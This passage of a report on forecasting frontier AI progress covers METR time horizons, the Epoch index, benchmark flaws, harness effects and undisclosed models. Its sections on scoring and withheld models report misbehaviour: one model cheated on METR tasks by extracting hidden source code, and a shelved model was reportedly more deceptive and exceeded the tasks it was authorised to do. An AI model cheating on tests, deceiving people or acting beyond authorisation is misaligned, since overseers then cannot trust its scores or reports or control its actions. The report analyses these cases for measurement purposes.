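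Unlike a benchmark score, the time horizon has no upper limit, so METR can fit a steady doubling time to it. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled roughly every 207 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found faster doubling in more recent data, with a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

A forecaster in January 2026 could have applied these rates to the next Claude model. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days later, and METR measured its horizon at 719 minutes.

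| Doubling time | Forecast from 320 minutes | Forecast from the ends of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 409 minutes | 217 to 931 minutes |
| 131 days | 471 minutes | 250 to 1,073 minutes |
| 89 days | 565 minutes | 300 to 1,287 minutes |

All three central forecasts were too low, but the result is inside all three ranges, so this comparison can't show which of the three growth rates is most accurate. Taken at face value, the two measurements imply a doubling in about 62 days. However, a forecaster who started from the top of the starting value's interval wouldn't have needed any growth to reach the result. METR also corrected its statistical method in March 2026, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. If the correction lowered the starting value to 256 minutes, even doubling every 89 days would give only about 450 minutes.

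A longer gap between models makes a better test, because the growth is larger relative to the measurement error. In 2025 METR's researchers reported that the horizon doubled every seven months and, as Ho and colleagues note, that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about eleven months later. Its predicted horizon is about 185 minutes with a seven-month doubling time and about 430 minutes with a four-month doubling time.

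If the interval around Claude Opus 4.6 is proportionally as wide as the one around Claude Opus 4.5, it runs from about 380 to 1,640 minutes. The four-month forecast is near the low end of that range, and the seven-month forecast is well outside it. So the long-run trend, which was based on more data, did worse than the tentative faster one.

Later models provide little evidence about whether the trend continued. In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its later measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol is disputed. A lower bound of 16 hours is consistent with an 89-day doubling time or any faster one. To test the trend further, METR would need longer tasks and would need to time people doing them.

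### Epoch's capability scale

Epoch AI launched the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2025, according to its *Impact Report 2025*, so any test of the index from an earlier starting point is a backtest. The months since then allow a test closer to a real forecast. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier was rising by about 15 points a year. The best model that month was GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.7.

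Extending that rate gives about 162 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5. It gives 165.6 for early September, when GPT-6 Astra reached 167. Both errors are smaller than the roughly 3 points of uncertainty that Epoch AI gives for frontier models.

This test can distinguish between the rates of progress before and after April 2024. Epoch AI estimated that progress was about 90% faster in the later period, which puts the earlier rate near 8 points a year. That rate would have predicted a score of about 160.5 for September, more than 6 points below GPT-6 Astra's score. But the test covers only nine months and starts from a single model, whose score could be off by a few points.

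The record rose in steps here too. GPT-6 Astra raised it from about 2.5 points below the 15-point line to more than a point above it.

Ho and colleagues also found a way to convert their capability scale into METR's time horizon. With C as a model's estimated ability, the horizon in minutes is about

exp(3.69C − 4.58).

The fit between ability and the logarithm of the horizon was good, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median R² of 0.62 when individual benchmarks were used to predict the horizon. GPT-5's ability of 2.65 gives a horizon of about 180 minutes, while METR measured 214 minutes.

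Adding half a year of progress at 0.55 units a year puts the frontier at 2.92 in February 2026, which the formula converts to a time horizon of about 500 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon was 719 minutes. The forecast was somewhat low, but the formula turns small errors in ability into large errors in the horizon. An ability 0.1 higher would have raised the forecast to about 720 minutes.

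### What reasoning models did to earlier fits

The clearest failures were forecasts based on data that predated reasoning models or included very few of them. In Ho and colleagues' backtest from the autumn of 2024, every model that set a record after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

Their forecast was only slightly low, partly because they fitted their line to several years of earlier models. A forecast based only on recent progress would have done much worse. On their scale, scores rose from 1.60 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or about 0.17 a year. Extending that line gives 2.0 for August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 2.65. OpenAI's o1-mini had already passed 2.0 in September 2024, less than three months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A longer window isn't always better, though, since recent data gave the better forecast for METR's horizon.

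Pimpale and colleagues included two reasoning models, o1-mini and o1, among the 17 they studied. Their results gave no sign that such models would greatly improve agents. With the simple agent, o1 solved 34% of SWE-bench Verified, against 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RE-Bench. They warned that reasoning models might make progress faster than their forecasts implied. The warning was right for Cybench, RE-Bench and the simple agent on SWE-bench Verified, but it didn't help forecasters decide how much to raise their estimates.

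Zhang and colleagues' limits suggest that forecasts from pretraining compute were more likely to fail in mathematics than on knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU-Pro. At a given amount of pretraining compute, the limits on the knowledge-heavy tests held fairly well, while the limit on mathematics kept rising. Pretraining figures leave out the compute used for reinforcement learning, which works well in mathematics and had started to matter more there than any other part of training.

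Forecasters could adjust quickly once the data included reasoning models. Epoch AI's survey accepted responses before and after OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was around 30% too low in responses from before the announcement and around 10% too high in those from after it.

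## Is the public record good enough to forecast from?

Several forecasts for January 2026 were hard to score because the results used different agents or limits, or covered only some of the tasks. Sceptics argue that this is the main weakness of forecasting from public results, and that a better curve won't help if the data behind it are poor. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) makes this case in the most detail. Costa set out to forecast when frontier models would reach certain milestones, found that the public data couldn't support the analysis without strong assumptions, and published an audit of the data instead.

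### Compute and capability figures for the same models

Costa's audit covers public evidence on 62 models up to 12 August 2026. To relate capability to training compute, a forecaster needs both figures for the same model. Costa measured capability by METR's 50% time horizon.

| Models in the sample | With a compute estimate | With a METR horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 closed models | 8 | 26 | 7 |
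| 35 open-weight models | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Compute estimates are missing for 19 of the 27 closed models, including all those from 2026, so we can learn little about the current frontier from the seven cases with complete data. Fitting a line to those seven also couldn't show whether longer horizons came from more compute, better algorithms or changes in testing.

Costa accepts that forecasts from release dates, which don't need compute figures, can be useful. But they rely on capability figures, and 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73.2%) come from METR's Time Horizon 1.1. If METR's tasks favour one kind of model, all 52 results share that error, so they provide much less evidence than 52 independent measurements would.

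That percentage depends heavily on how Costa built the sample. METR reports a horizon at 50% success and another at 80%, and two horizons for each of 26 models would account for all 52 results. Results in an audit built around the many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index would probably be less concentrated. Costa's paper is also a single-author preprint. Costa selected the models and lists four known omissions, so the percentages describe that selection rather than the whole field.

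### Joining old and new versions of a test

METR replaced the first version of its task collection with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. If the new tasks had changed every model's horizon by the same factor, the growth rate would have stayed the same. Costa tested this on models with results from both versions, by fitting

g(new result) = α + β × g(old result),

where g is a transformation such as the logarithm. A β of 1 means that the new version only shifts the scale. Any other value stretches or compresses it.

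For the METR horizons, β was 1.206 (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). At that value, a horizon that doubles on the old scale grows about 2.3-fold on the new one, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 5.8 months without any change in the models. Some of the apparent acceleration in METR's results could therefore come from the new tasks.

METR (2026) had given a similar warning when it released the new version. It hadn't retested the models from before 2023, so it couldn't directly compare the two growth rates over the whole period. It also found the trend somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

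However, Costa's test used only seven models. Costa calculates that a test this size has an 80% chance of detecting a β that differs from 1 by about 25%, but that detecting a 10% difference would take about 31 models.

The comparison between MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, used just six. β was 0.98 when Costa applied the inverse sigmoid to the scores, 1.31 for the raw scores and 1.98 for their logarithms. The inverse sigmoid is a more natural choice for scores between 0 and 1, but the interval for that β runs from 0.79 to 1.16, so a value near 1 doesn't establish that the scales match. A perfect match is unlikely anyway, because MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options.

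### Faulty problems and memorised answers

Even a benchmark that never changes can give misleading scores. In each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a model must repair software so that it passes tests the model can't see. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned. In one case, the repair had to include a function called "get_annotation", so correct repairs that used another name failed.

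If no model could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. A forecaster who assumed a ceiling of 100% would badly underestimate the strongest models. On a simple sigmoid, a score of 80% puts a model's ability 1.4 units above the benchmark's difficulty if the ceiling is 100%, but 3.0 units above it if the ceiling is 84%.

But models do pass some of these problems. Claude Fable 5 later scored 95.0%, leaving 25 of the 500 unsolved, so unless the problems had changed by then, it passed at least 57 of the 82.

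Memorization probably explains some of this. The problems come from public code, and OpenAI got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reproduce details of certain problems or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a later software version's release notes, which named a parameter that the hidden tests required.

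OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some of these faults raise scores, because tests that check too little accept incomplete repairs, a problem engineers found in 9.4% of the tasks. A forecaster therefore can't correct for the faults just by lowering the curve's maximum.

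### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, compares models using standard software that carries forward only the notes they write. The foundation also has a Provider Adapter, which preserves a model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for the model of 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with the adapter.

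The software affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the standard software at maximum effort.

ARC Prize keeps the standard software because it puts every developer's models on equal terms. OpenAI objects that generic software can hide what a model does in the company's own products. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history.

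A forecast can use either set-up, as long as it doesn't mix them. TNW admits that its coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard software. On a simple sigmoid, the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, both on the standard software, is a gain of 3.0 units of ability, while a rise from 7.8% to 99.9% would be a gain of 9.4. Mixing the set-ups therefore makes the improvement look about three times as large. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result with clear labels.

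### Deciding what counts as success

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting a fault in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts.

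| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, which would take more than a year even if the horizon doubled every 89 days.

None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

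METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model wasn't far ahead of its competitors partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems sensible for judging one model, but a forecaster can't use the conclusion as independent evidence that the trend continued.

### Test tasks and everyday work

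Most public results come from tasks that software can check. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on these results greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research work.

The OpenAI figures look low beside METR's. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's November disclosure, the company's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% chance of success on tasks of at least 16 hours.

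These figures describe different models and very different tasks. OpenAI also warns that its staff may change what they give the agents as the agents improve, and if the new work is harder, the success rate will understate progress. Even so, the rate for the shorter tasks doubled from 23% in March. The figures are a good reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of an ordinary job an agent can finish, but they are weaker evidence that progress is slow.

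METR has started to fill this gap. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on capabilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

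### Models that outsiders never test

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was also supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

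A public trend leaves out a model like this. An outsider who saw no new OpenAI record that October could have concluded that progress had stalled, even though the company had built a model that was better in at least some respects. Without published scores, we can't tell how much better it was.

If the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows, progress looks slower to outsiders than it is. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI companies' best internal model gains 14 index points a year, and that each model is released three months after it is ready. The public trend then runs 3.5 points below the internal one but rises at the same rate. If the delay grows from three months to nine over the next year, public models gain only 7 points that year while internal models still gain 14.

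This isn't an error if the forecast is about the best model customers can use, but it matters to a government that wants to know what companies can already do internally.

METR had a rare chance to compare the public record with a company's internal data when it worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three recent unreleased models, one of which had finished training in July. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

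Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7, and METR attributes the increase to data from new models the company hadn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The change is small compared with the width of the interval. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that it matters more than its size suggests, because adding the unreleased models rules out a reading that the public models alone still allow, in which progress jumped once at Claude Mythos and then continued at the old rate.

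The public scores of GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) imply a gain of about 16 points a year on the Epoch index. The Russian report gives a similar rate, 16.4 points a year since August 2025, on OpenAI's internal version of the index, so OpenAI's figures don't show a hidden acceleration. Epoch AI's estimate is lower, at 14 points a year since late 2024, but most of that gap could come from the different starting dates.

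### What better measurement can repair

Several of the faults have practical remedies, and Costa doesn't conclude that forecasting is impossible. When a benchmark changes, testers can run the same anchor models on the old and new versions. The anchors should range from weak to strong and come from several families. Open-weight models work well for this because anyone who keeps a copy can run it years later, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model.

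If METR tested open-weight models, forecasters would also have more models with both compute and capability figures, because all 35 in Costa's sample already have compute estimates. Forecasters would still have to guess how much compute went into the newest closed models.

Fixed agent software and token budgets would make scores easier to compare. Costa's example is a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The evaluation controlled both, placed models on a latent-capability scale and reported the cost. Scores at a single budget can still understate the capability of a model that makes good use of extra computation, so it helps to test at several budgets.

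A common scale like Epoch's limits the damage from any one bad benchmark. Ho and colleagues showed this by fitting to random subsets of benchmarks. But combining benchmarks won't remove a bias they share, such as an excess of tasks that software can check, and it can't provide scores for withheld models.

Forecasts from training losses have many of the same problems once they predict a benchmark score. Flawed tests also distort the curve that maps loss to score, and pretraining loss can't explain why GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one set of software and 99.9% with another. But nobody needs to decide whether a model cheated to measure its loss. Developers can also include their own withheld models in a forecast, though not their competitors'.

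### What outsiders would gain from disclosure

Training compute is the most obvious missing data to add to the public record. It would let outsiders watch for a slowdown in compute growth, which forecasts from release dates would miss. METR had access to internal compute data at Anthropic and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning would be more useful than a single total. The gain in accuracy might be modest, though, since compute had no clear advantage over release dates in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest.

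Access to output probabilities would let evaluators make some measurements with far fewer queries. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of choosing the right letter on a multiple-choice question. An interface that returns probabilities would show this in one query, while an evaluator who sees only answers would need about 2,000 of them to estimate it within 2 percentage points. Outsiders could also use Patel and colleagues' proxy metrics on closed models if the interface returned probabilities for text they supplied. Probabilities would help less with long agent tasks, because the probability of the next token doesn't give the chance of completing the task.

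A published loss curve would probably add the least on its own, because it describes only one training run, and a forecast for a larger model needs losses from models of several sizes.

Testing before release could reduce the selection problem if evaluators are allowed to publish results for models that never come out. Charnock and colleagues match each of their three levels of access with an amount of information about the model. The lowest level might suit a minor update, while the highest might suit a model with a large jump in capabilities or one whose release depends on the results. They found that the time evaluators were given for testing ranged from none to more than 20 business days, and that two evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

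Recent evaluations show what companies now allow outside evaluators to do. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and ran five tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning but required approval of METR's post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. It also notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that depended on private information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

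More access can change an evaluator's judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of Anthropic's August report and other internal data. METR's researchers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

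### What developers say against disclosure

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

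Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators could leak or misuse what they learn, and that supervising them takes staff time. They think companies can manage most of these problems with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. These measures protect secrets while a few evaluators work, but other forecasters get no data unless the evaluators can publish some of the results.

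The case for secrecy is much stronger for training methods than for summary figures. Anthropic let METR publish the 1.9 estimate and the months in which the unreleased models finished training, neither of which reveals how to build them. A dated index score for each withheld model wouldn't reveal that either. Publishing the scores could still encourage a race by showing competitors how far behind they are, and outsiders would have to trust whoever calculated them.

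OpenAI has called on AI laboratories to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Sarma and colleagues warn that a company may be reluctant to develop or share such measures on its own because of competition and the possible effects on regulation and its reputation. They suggest joint industry commitments or information-sharing agreements arranged by governments.
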